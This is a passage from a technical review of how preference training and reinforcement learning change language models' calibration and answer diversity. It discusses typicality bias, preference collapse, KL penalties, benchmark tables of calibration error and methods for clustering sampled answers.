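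### Do raters really prefer familiar text?

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and computed each response's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted $\alpha$ by checking how well the difference in log-probability predicted which response had the higher helpfulness rating.

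The estimates were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other response in its pair had 42% to 47% higher odds of being preferred. The estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49 when the analysis used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

Five smaller base models also gave the preferred response a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs from four other preference datasets, compared with 50% by chance. Each dataset supplied 2,500 pairs. This is weaker evidence, because preferred responses may be both better and more predictable, and because GPT-4, rather than people, judged the responses in one of the datasets.

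The HelpSteer result is good evidence that typicality predicts ratings, but somewhat weaker evidence of a bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness. If clear writing is also more predictable, part of the estimated $\alpha$ is a reasonable preference for clarity. Either way, the effect on the model's probabilities would be the same, because the formula only requires that reward rise with the starting log-probability.

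A more serious problem is that the test estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, a per-token $\alpha$ of 0.57 corresponds to a whole-answer $\alpha$ of 0.0057. At $\beta = 0.1$, that makes the power about 1.06, whereas putting 0.57 straight into the formula would make it 6.7. So the test is evidence that sharpening occurs, but it doesn't measure how strong the sharpening is.

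Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve this bias, because it is in the preferences themselves. The same paper found no built-in tendency to reduce variety in supervised fine-tuning, which left some models less varied than the target data and others more varied. This is consistent with how supervised fine-tuning works. It minimises log loss, a strictly proper score, so at the optimum it narrows a model only if the training data are narrow.

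### Preference collapse

Preference training can narrow a model's answers even when the raters are unbiased. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe a case where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A model that maximises reward with no penalty always gives the first answer, even if the reward model has captured the 51–49 split perfectly.

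With a KL penalty, the solution for two answers is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{starting odds} \times (\text{odds that people prefer it})^{1/\beta}$$

The model reproduces the split among people only if $\beta = 1$ and it initially gave both answers the same probability. The table shows how often the optimal model would choose the majority's answer over the other answer in three cases.

| $\beta$ | 51% prefer it, model starts at 50% | 60% prefer it, model starts at 50% | 51% prefer it, model starts at 10% |
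|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a large $\beta$, the model mostly keeps its starting preferences, and with a small $\beta$, it exaggerates the majority's preferences. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" only for the extreme case, in which the starting model gives one of the two answers almost no probability and the penalty keeps it there. They show that replacing the KL divergence with another measure in the same broad family does not remove the bias.

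To see whether this happens in practice, they generated pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared the starting model's probabilities for each pair. These were very often close to 0% and 100%, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suggest that response length is partly responsible, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. But a short and a long response can express the same view and still have very different probabilities, so lopsided probabilities for individual texts don't show that the model has dropped a minority opinion.

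Matching the split among raters also isn't always desirable. If 51% of people prefer one explanation of photosynthesis, there is no reason for a chatbot to give the other one 49% of the time. The argument matters most for questions of taste or opinion, where the proportions are the information someone wants.

### Rewards for sounding certain

Reward models can also favour certainty directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response. When the reward models compared two copies of the same response, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3, they consistently favoured the confident copy, whether the response was good or bad. When the worse response had the high score and the better one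 had the low score, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without the scores.

By the formula above, adding $c$ to the reward for a confident phrase multiplies the phrase's odds by $e^{c/\beta}$. A bonus of 0.2 at $\beta = 0.1$ makes the phrase about seven times as likely relative to the alternative, whether or not the answer is right. Leng and colleagues found that after PPO or DPO, models mostly stated high confidence on a test of common sense, while the same models used a wider range of scores before that training.

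Numerical confidence scores are rare in ordinary preference data, so the reward models were judging text unlike their training data. But a comparison during training suggests that the bias does affect the final model. Leng and colleagues ran PPO with prompts that asked for a confidence score, once with the ordinary reward model and once with a version retrained to prefer low confidence on bad answers. With the same prompts, the retrained version produced better-calibrated models, so the difference came from the reward model.

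The automatic check in RLVR removes any preference for confident wording, but it doesn't reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, an answer gets the same reward whether the model says it is 51% or 99% sure.

A right-or-wrong reward distorts the model's own probabilities. Its expected value is the linear score from the previous section, which, as *SanSi* (2026) points out, is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option.

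*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that, without an added incentive for variety, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. The proof shows less than this, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward and is therefore also optimal. In the paper's experiment, RLVR on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B raised its average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and overconfidence grew.

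A more direct test is to change only the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) did this with three small models, comparing a correctness-only reward with rewards that include a Brier-type penalty. The correctness-only reward generally produced more overconfident models. In the one exception, many of the model's outputs had an invalid format, which distorted its accuracy.

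### Does the KL penalty prevent collapse?

In an earlier paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed that maximising reward alone shrinks a model's distribution to a degenerate one, and argued that the KL penalty avoids this. They interpret the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a short proof along similar lines. The penalty contains an entropy bonus, and since $e^{r/\beta}$ is never zero, every answer that had some probability at the start still has some at the end.

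GX-Chen and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion from the same formula, mostly because they use the word "collapse" differently. A probability of $10^{-43}$ is not zero, so the proof is correct, but no one will ever see that answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward and the KL term only opposes it, so the result depends on tuning $\beta$. KL-regularised training therefore doesn't have to collapse, but its optimum is very narrow when $\beta$ is small and rewards are unequal.

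If two correct answers both earn a reward of 1, the reward term in the ratio formula disappears. Training then keeps the answers in their starting proportions at every $\beta$, including any imbalance the starting model had.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. But 2 should have kept its share under the formula, which also can't explain the runs that ended on 2. Real training can evidently narrow a model more than the optimum requires. One likely reason is that training reinforces the answers the model happens to sample, so an early lead grows, and a weak penalty is slow to correct it.

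### How far real training goes

In ordinary RLHF the error is usually in the other direction, because developers stop long before the optimum. In an idealised case, each training step multiplies every answer's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and then rescales. After $t$ steps the model is at $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta t r(y)}$, up to rescaling, which is exactly the optimum for a penalty of $\beta = 1/(\eta t)$. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a larger $\beta$. Xiao and colleagues also accept that early stopping reduces the bias, but point out that the target remains biased.

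At $\beta = 0.001$, the formula predicts practically one answer per prompt. But Bai and colleagues reported a temperature of about 0.6 for Anthropic's models on the gender-bias test, which corresponds to a power of only about 1.7. Applied to the four answers above, that power would raise the probability of A from 0.40 to 0.49 and lower the entropy from 1.28 to 1.15 nats, a much smaller change than the one in the table.

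Preference training can raise or lower the variety of a model's answers, depending on how variety is measured. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model against a reward model with two standard algorithms. The variety of meanings in its answers fell from 0.22 to 0.19 on their scale, the variety of wording rose from 0.41 to about 0.50, and the number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed. The effect also depends on the training recipe. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found that ten sampled answers were all much the same on 4.0% of questions for one openly released model and on 0.5% for another.

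## Calibration before and after alignment training

Preference training can make a model overconfident in several ways, and an early, much-cited measurement of its effect on calibration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4's base model and its RLHF model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam skills came mainly from pretraining. On a subset of MMLU, OpenAI also compared the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A to D with how often that letter was right. The two generally matched for the base model but not for the RLHF model, and OpenAI wrote that "post-training hurts calibration significantly".

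In the exams, GPT-4 wrote an explanation, sampled at a temperature of 0.3, before choosing a letter, while the calibration test used the probabilities it assigned to the letters. The GPT-4 Technical Report therefore doesn't quite show equal accuracy and worse calibration on the same set of answers. The calibration test also covered only one model and part of one benchmark, and OpenAI did not disclose the details of the training.

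### Seven pairs of open models

Hu and colleagues came much closer to a controlled comparison. They took seven models released in both base and aligned versions, gave both versions the same questions in the same format, and computed accuracy and ECE from the same set of probabilities. Their main test, MMLU-Pro, has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four. Each prompt contained five solved examples, so the base models could readily follow the question-and-answer format.

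| Model | Base accuracy | Aligned accuracy | Base ECE | Aligned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

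After alignment training, accuracy rose in three models and fell in four, with no change larger than three percentage points. Average accuracy across the seven changed by less than a tenth of a point, while average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.04 to 0.51. Measuring only accuracy on this test would have missed the loss of calibration.

The error is almost all overconfidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Hu and colleagues found that the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. The 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 33.6%, and its ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.60. When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which here is 0.93 minus 0.34, or about 0.60. If the model had been completely certain of every answer, its ECE would have been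 0.66, so its calibration had little room to get worse.

Calibration also got worse where accuracy clearly improved. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, alignment training raised the same model's accuracy from 54% to 63% and its ECE from 0.02 to 0.33. The model's score rose from 16% to 56% on the hardest problems in a competition mathematics test, and from 19% to 77% on a test of following precise instructions. Few users would give up these gains for better probabilities on exam questions, but the gains don't make the model's confidence figures more trustworthy.

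Hu and colleagues write that the loss of calibration "appears to be an inherent side effect" of current methods, but seven models from two developers are thin support for "inherent". The aligned models' ECE varied by a factor of two, and Llama-3.1-8B, which they tested separately, lost much less calibration than the others, so the training recipe probably matters a good deal. The base models weren't all well calibrated either. Qwen2.5-3B had an ECE of 0.18 on GPQA before alignment training raised it to 0.35. Because the study compares finished releases, it can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and any reinforcement learning on mathematics that the developers included.

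### The effect of the chat format

Assistants normally receive text inside a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Base models have no such template, so part of the difference in calibration between a base model and an assistant could come from the prompt format rather than the training.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two by testing aligned models both with and without the template. They used six pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU. These are the averages over the six:

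| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Aligned model, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Aligned model, chat template | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Of the 16-point rise in ECE, about 13 points came from training and the other three from the chat template.

Alignment training made all six models more accurate, so a single-answer benchmark would show an alignment bonus for each. But the Brier score, which reflects both accuracy and calibration, got worse for all six because the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy. The size of that loss again varied by model. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

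### Reading confidence from tokens, samples and words

The results so far use token-based confidence, the probability a model assigns to the tokens of an answer. This works well when the whole answer is one letter, but badly when a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might assign 40% to "Paris", 35% to "It's Paris" and 20% to "The capital of France is Paris". The total probability of the answer is 95%, but no single string has a probability above 40%.

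Sampled confidence avoids this problem. The evaluator draws many answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Verbal confidence is simpler still, since the evaluator asks the model to state its confidence as a percentage or in words such as "somewhat high". In a hybrid called P(True), the evaluator shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability of the token "true".

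Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, 2025) used the sampled version, drawing answers at temperature 1. They tested base and aligned models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. They asked for answers in three styles: a single word, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought). The base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. The aligned models were not reliably calibrated in any of the three styles.

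It is surprising that base models do so well, because nobody trains them to match their confidence to meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it with log loss. Suppose that on some set of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, and that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Someone could improve the model by scaling down every phrasing of that meaning until they total 60%, and scaling up everything else. The average loss per question would fall by

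$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

which is the KL divergence between the true and stated odds. Pretraining minimises exactly this loss, so a well-trained base model should already have made any improvement that is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that being calibrated over meanings is equivalent to having no improvement of this particular kind left to make. The other steps of their argument, including the assumption that pretraining finds the easy improvements, have only partial proofs.

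To make the correction, a model has to adjust its first token according to how likely it is to end up at each meaning. This is feasible for an answer like "Paris", but much harder when the model has to work through a problem before it can predict its answer. That would explain why step-by-step reasoning harms calibration even in base models. Some of the overconfidence of modern assistants may therefore come from reasoning before they answer, and would be there without preference training.

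This explanation also gives a reason to expect alignment training to harm calibration. RLHF maximises a reward, and a model that is 70% sure and right 60% of the time doesn't generally get more reward by becoming less sure, so RLHF lacks the pressure that kept the base model calibrated.

The evidence on verbal confidence is less clear. As Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recount, Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that aligned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. This suggested that alignment training had damaged the probabilities but left the model able to describe its own uncertainty. In more recent tests, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four MMLU options in turn as the answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. Averaged over their six models, however, alignment training and the chat template together raised ECE from 0.10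 to 0.29 for P(True), from 0.39 to 0.61 for percentages, and from 0.34 to 0.50 for confidence in words. The stated percentages were poorly calibrated even for the base models, perhaps because those models had no training in answering such questions.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 2023 result, because three of the four options on each question are wrong, and in ordinary use a model states its confidence only in the answer it chose. But Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked about the model's own answers and also found poor verbal calibration. They gave 1,500 short factual questions to a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and measured root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does because it squares them. The error was 0.78 for stated confidence, 0.70 for P(True)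 and 0.25 for agreement among 16 sampled answers.

So the same model can look badly or moderately calibrated on the same questions, depending on how the evaluator measures its confidence. The sampled figure also has weaknesses. Matta and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, which makes answers agree more often than the model's own probabilities imply (a 60–40 split between two tokens becomes about 69–31). In a separate test, rewording a question changed the sampled confidence by 0.16 on average.

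Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In another experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the aligned model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. The models were more confident in answers that appeared to be their own, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with words. The probabilities of four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, their average total ranged from about 198% to 315% when the options appeared in the model's own replies, and from 135% to 243% when they came from the user. GPT-5.2 had the same bias, with gaps of 8 to 22 points.

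A model has some reason to trust an answer it gave, since it would normally give the one it rated most likely. That reason doesn't apply in this experiment, because the researchers chose the answers and put each of the four options in the model's replies in turn. The results show that an aligned model's stated confidence depends partly on the layout of the conversation, but not whether alignment training creates this bias, because the researchers report the test only for aligned models.

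### Calibration and discrimination

As the earlier example of a model that is 70% sure of everything showed, good calibration is not enough. The model also needs to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. This is called discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

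$$\text{AUROC} = P(\hat p_{\text{right}} > \hat p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\hat p_{\text{right}} = \hat p_{\text{wrong}})$$

A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table compares three models that are each right 70% of the time. The second and third give the same answers, which are right for 95% of one half of the questions and 45% of the other half.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
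|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on every question | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 on the easier half, 0.45 on the harder half | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.999 on the easier half, 0.99 on the harder half | 0.29 | 0.80 |

The third model has terrible calibration, but its confidence scores contain the same information as the second model's. A sample of graded answers would show that a confidence of 0.999 corresponds to 95% accuracy and 0.99 to 45%. No similar correction would help the first model. A rise in ECE could therefore mean that training has distorted the scale of a model's confidence or, much more seriously, that it has destroyed the information behind it.

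Matta and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with Nemotron, a version that Nvidia had trained further with RLHF. They measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed. Calibration error improved slightly after RLHF, from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so the model's confidence gave no indication of which answers were right.

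This result would be striking if it held up, but it has two problems. The "before" figures are identical to the paper's figures for an instruction-tuned Llama, so the paper seems to compare an aligned model with one given additional RLHF, rather than a base model with an aligned one. The test also used only 200 questions, few enough that sampling error alone can easily move an AUROC by 0.04 or 0.05, and the starting value of 0.591 was not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The result is a good reason to report AUROC alongside ECE, but it is weak evidence about what RLHF usually does.

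### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Evidence from RLVR bears on alignment training only by analogy. Ma and colleagues, whose Qwen3-8B model became more confident during RLVR, conclude that this training makes overconfidence worse. Their full results are more mixed than that. These are averages over five sets of competition mathematics problems, before and after RLVR:

| | Token confidence, before | Token confidence, after | Verbal confidence, before | Verbal confidence, after |
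|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

ECE fell for both token and verbal confidence. Ma and colleagues argue that this is a trivial consequence of higher accuracy, and they prefer positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By that measure, overconfidence rose for token confidence but fell for verbal confidence. As they define it, positive calibration error adds up some of the terms in ECE and so could never be larger than ECE, yet several of their values are. They presumably averaged over only the answers in the overconfident bins, in which case the figure measures how overconfident those answers were but not how many there were.

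The fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm, since higher accuracy doesn't lower it in the same mechanical way. It means the model became worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on these problems. On three sets of programming problems, however, AUROC rose after RLVR, in one case from 0.66 to 0.79. Qwen3-8B had also been through alignment training before the experiment, so it was already overconfident at the start.

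In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models with RLVR on mathematics, then measured the models' verbal confidence on both mathematics and different material, such as trivia, graduate-level science and questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 41% → 57% | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.58 → 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Other | 44% → 48% | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
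| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 56% → 67% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other | 51% → 47% | 0.34 → 0.48 | 0.65 → 0.55 |
| Llama-8B (trained on a reasoning model's outputs) | Mathematics | 33% → 59% | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.61 → 0.51 |
| Llama-8B (trained on a reasoning model's outputs) | Other | 46% → 40% | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.61 → 0.52 |

On mathematics, ECE fell for all three models. If nearly all of the error is overconfidence, adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough estimate of average confidence. For Qwen3-8B, the sum is about 98% before training and 99% after it. When a model is this confident throughout, its ECE falls as its accuracy rises, even if it has not become any better at estimating its own uncertainty.

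On the other questions, accuracy did not improve enough to hide the problem, and it fell for two of the models. Qwen3-8B's estimated average confidence on these questions rose from about 85% to 95%, while its accuracy dropped by four points. AUROC fell in five of the six rows. It ended at 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, so the model tended to state slightly higher confidence when it was wrong than when it was right.

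A developer who measured ECE only on problems like those in training would therefore see an improvement after RLVR and miss the damage elsewhere. Matta and colleagues point out that calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions. A model can be perfectly calibrated on a whole benchmark but badly miscalibrated on one subject within it.

### Questions with one right answer

ECE and AUROC both require someone to mark each answer right or wrong, and all of these comparisons use questions that are easy to mark. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say they can't tell whether the same overconfidence occurs in more subjective tasks.

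When a request has many good answers, calibration can wrongly rank a less varied model above a more varied one. In the earlier amino-acid example, the model that always replies "glycine" has a confidence of 1 and is always right, so its ECE is zero. The model that picks evenly among all 20 amino acids gives each answer a probability of 0.05 and is also always right, so its ECE is 0.95. By this measure the second model is badly underconfident, but its probabilities are spread out because all 20 answers are correct.

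Calibration of the top answer also doesn't measure how a model distributes the rest of its probability. If a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6, it could put the other 0.4 on one alternative or spread it over a hundred, and ECE would be the same. The difference matters a great deal for repeated attempts and for simulating a population's answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues group answers by meaning, which handles multiple phrasings of the same answer but discards information about the phrasing. A model that answers "Paris" in a hundred different sentences has the same sampled confidence as one that repeats the same sentence a hundred times.

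## Diversity of repeated answers to one question

Any measurement of diversity, like sampled confidence, depends on deciding which answers mean the same thing. Ten samples from a language model are usually ten different strings, but an evaluator might count them as ten answers, three or one, depending on how they are grouped. Changing the grouping method can change the measured diversity more than alignment training does.

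### Ways of grouping answers

The cheapest method compares spelling. The evaluator breaks each answer into pairs of neighbouring characters, then divides the number of pairs that two answers share by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard similarity between "It is safe" and "It is not safe", computed over pairs of adjacent characters, is 0.75, although the two answers contradict each other. The similarity between "Nothing happens" and "You will be fine" is only about 0.04, although either could be the same reassuring answer to a question about swallowing seeds.

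An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, so texts about similar things get similar lists. The lists are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. This measure can identify paraphrases, but it also gives high scores to texts that share a topic and disagree about it.

A third option is an entailment model, which judges whether one statement follows from another. Two answers count as the same if each follows from the other. This test is strict, because a longer answer that adds a detail doesn't follow from the shorter one.

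For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to judge whether two answers to the same question differ. They count two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained the model on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100.

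### Ten samples on TruthfulQA

Liu sampled ten answers from an aligned version of Qwen3-14B to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The temperature was 1, and answers were limited to 40 tokens. All ten answers fell into a single cluster on 40% of the questions when grouped by Jaccard similarity, and on 79% when grouped by embeddings.

On a subset of 200 questions, Liu also tried entailment models of different sizes:

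| Method | Questions with a single cluster |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, similarity of at least 0.85 | 71.5% |
| Jaccard, similarity of at least 0.4 | 28.5% |
| Entailment, largest model | 9.0% |
| Entailment, medium model | 6.0% |

The threshold matters as much as the method. With embeddings, the single-cluster rate on 200 questions ranged from 95.5% at a threshold of 0.70 to 18.0% at 0.95. (The main text of the paper has the rate rising as the threshold gets stricter, which is impossible, since a stricter threshold can only split clusters. The figures here are from its appendix.)

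Liu takes the gap between 40% and 79% as evidence of repetition hidden by changes of wording. Some of the gap probably is, but the embedding figures are less reliable than they look. On 50 questions answered by another aligned model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, one embedding model found a single cluster of answers for 78% of questions and another did so for 92%, yet their cluster counts for individual questions had a correlation of only 0.03. When answers were clustered by Jaccard similarity, the same model had a single cluster on just 1.0% of 200 questions.

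None of these levels means much alone. It is more useful to apply one method to a model before and after alignment training, which Liu did with Jaccard similarity on the 200 questions:

| Model | Stage | Single cluster | Average clusters in ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| | Aligned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
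| | Then DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| | Then DPO and RLVR (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The change in Qwen3-14B is very large. It is small in the other two families, and 4.0% of 200 questions is only eight. Liu concludes that DPO drives the collapse, which is fair for the single-cluster rate in the Mistral family, but supervised fine-tuning and DPO each lowered that model's average number of clusters by about 0.6. In the Tulu 3 family, the average fell after supervised fine-tuning and mostly recovered in the later stages. Qwen's developers have not released a version with supervised fine-tuning alone, so nobody outside the company can do the same breakdown by training stage for the model that lost the most diversity.

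The 40-token limit also inflates the headline figures. When Liu let the aligned Qwen model write longer answers to 50 of the questions, the single-cluster rate fell from 32% at 40 tokens to 10% at 100 and 8% at 200, and the average number of clusters rose from 3.0 to 8.3. The base model stayed near 0% throughout, so the gap between the models became much smaller but did not disappear. Longer answers can vary more in wording without varying in substance, so the lower rates aren't necessarily more accurate. Embeddings could help check this, but Liu gives no embedding figures for any base model.

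The Jaccard results also look inconsistent. In a side test of numerical precision on 30 questions, Liu reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers formed a single cluster on 63.3% of questions at a threshold of 0.6. The main comparison uses a looser threshold of 0.4, which should give a higher rate, but the rate there is 1.0%. The two tests presumably measured overlap differently, perhaps using pairs of words in one and pairs of letters in the other. The absolute rates therefore deserve little trust, but the comparison between base and aligned models still holds as long as both went through the same procedure.

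Raising the temperature reduced the single-cluster rate somewhat. With five samples for each of 50 questions, the rate was 62% at a temperature of 0.3, 46% at 0.7, 42% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5. Liu also tried a temperature of 0.7 and two cut-offs for unlikely tokens on the 200 questions. None reduced the rate below 28.5%, and Liu concluded that changes to sampling cannot undo the loss. But all three settings make sampling narrower, so they should not be expected to add variety.

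### Why agreement can defeat uncertainty estimates

Many methods for detecting a model's errors rely on disagreement among its samples. One common method clusters the answers by meaning and computes semantic entropy, the entropy of the clusters' shares of the answers. Ten answers that split 6–3–1 have a semantic entropy of 0.90. Ten answers in one cluster have a semantic entropy of zero, whether they are all right or all wrong. All questions with a single cluster therefore get the same score, and the AUROC of semantic entropy on those questions is exactly 0.5. Drawing more samples doesn't help if they all agree.

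Liu found that token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token as it writes one answer, still had an AUROC of 0.603 on these questions. Token entropy also falls during alignment training, but less completely. In the Mistral family, it fell from 1.18 nats in the base model to 1.06 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.78 after DPO. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also distinguishes variety in token predictions from variety in whole answers, and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently.

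Semantic entropy can't rank questions whose answers all fall into one cluster against each other, but it can still rank them against questions with several clusters, so it keeps some practical use. Over all 790 questions, both semantic entropy and token entropy performed poorly, with AUROCs of 0.548 (using Jaccard clusters) and 0.599 respectively.

TruthfulQA questions have right answers, so a good assistant should give the same answer each time. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model replied ten times in different words that they pass harmlessly through the body, which counts as a single cluster. Agreement is a problem when the shared answer is false, and this must happen fairly often. A judge model marked 54.6% of the answers in the full set as correct, so if embeddings put 79% of questions in a single cluster, then for at least 24% of questions the answers all agree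 and are wrong. That bound depends on the accuracy of both the embeddings and the judge. All of Liu's models were also small by current standards, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and ran in compressed form.

### Comparisons that isolate preference training

An earlier experiment gives firmer evidence about which training stage reduces variety. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF using models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, some for summarising Reddit posts and others for following general instructions. RLHF, which included a KL penalty, started from the fine-tuned model, so any difference between the two came from the preference stage.

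They drew 16 outputs at temperature 1 for each of 500 inputs and measured variety in three ways: the number of distinct word sequences (adjusted for length), the average distance between embeddings, and how often sentences from different outputs contradicted or entailed each other. RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers to a given input. Because the measures have different weaknesses, this result is harder to attribute to the grouping method than Liu's is.

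Kirk and colleagues also pooled one output per input to test whether a model writes similarly whatever it is asked. RLHF reduced this variety too, but by less and only on some measures. Despite the loss of variety, the RLHF models did their tasks better than the fine-tuned ones, including on unfamiliar material such as news articles for a model trained to summarise Reddit posts.

A count of different answers can't always show whether the variation reflects consistent differences between individuals, which matters to a researcher who wants to simulate people. If you ask 150 people twice which colour they associate with "chalk", each person's two answers tend to be closer to each other than to other people's. A model that picks colours at random would produce a wide spread of answers without resembling such a group.

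Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested for this second kind of variety. They asked models for the colour most associated with each of 199 words, twice for each of 150 simulated people. For each word they then compared the average distance between one person's two answers, $\Delta E_{\text{internal}}$, with the average distance between different people's answers, $\Delta E_{\text{population}}$:

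$$d = \frac{|\Delta E_{\text{internal}} - \Delta E_{\text{population}}|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

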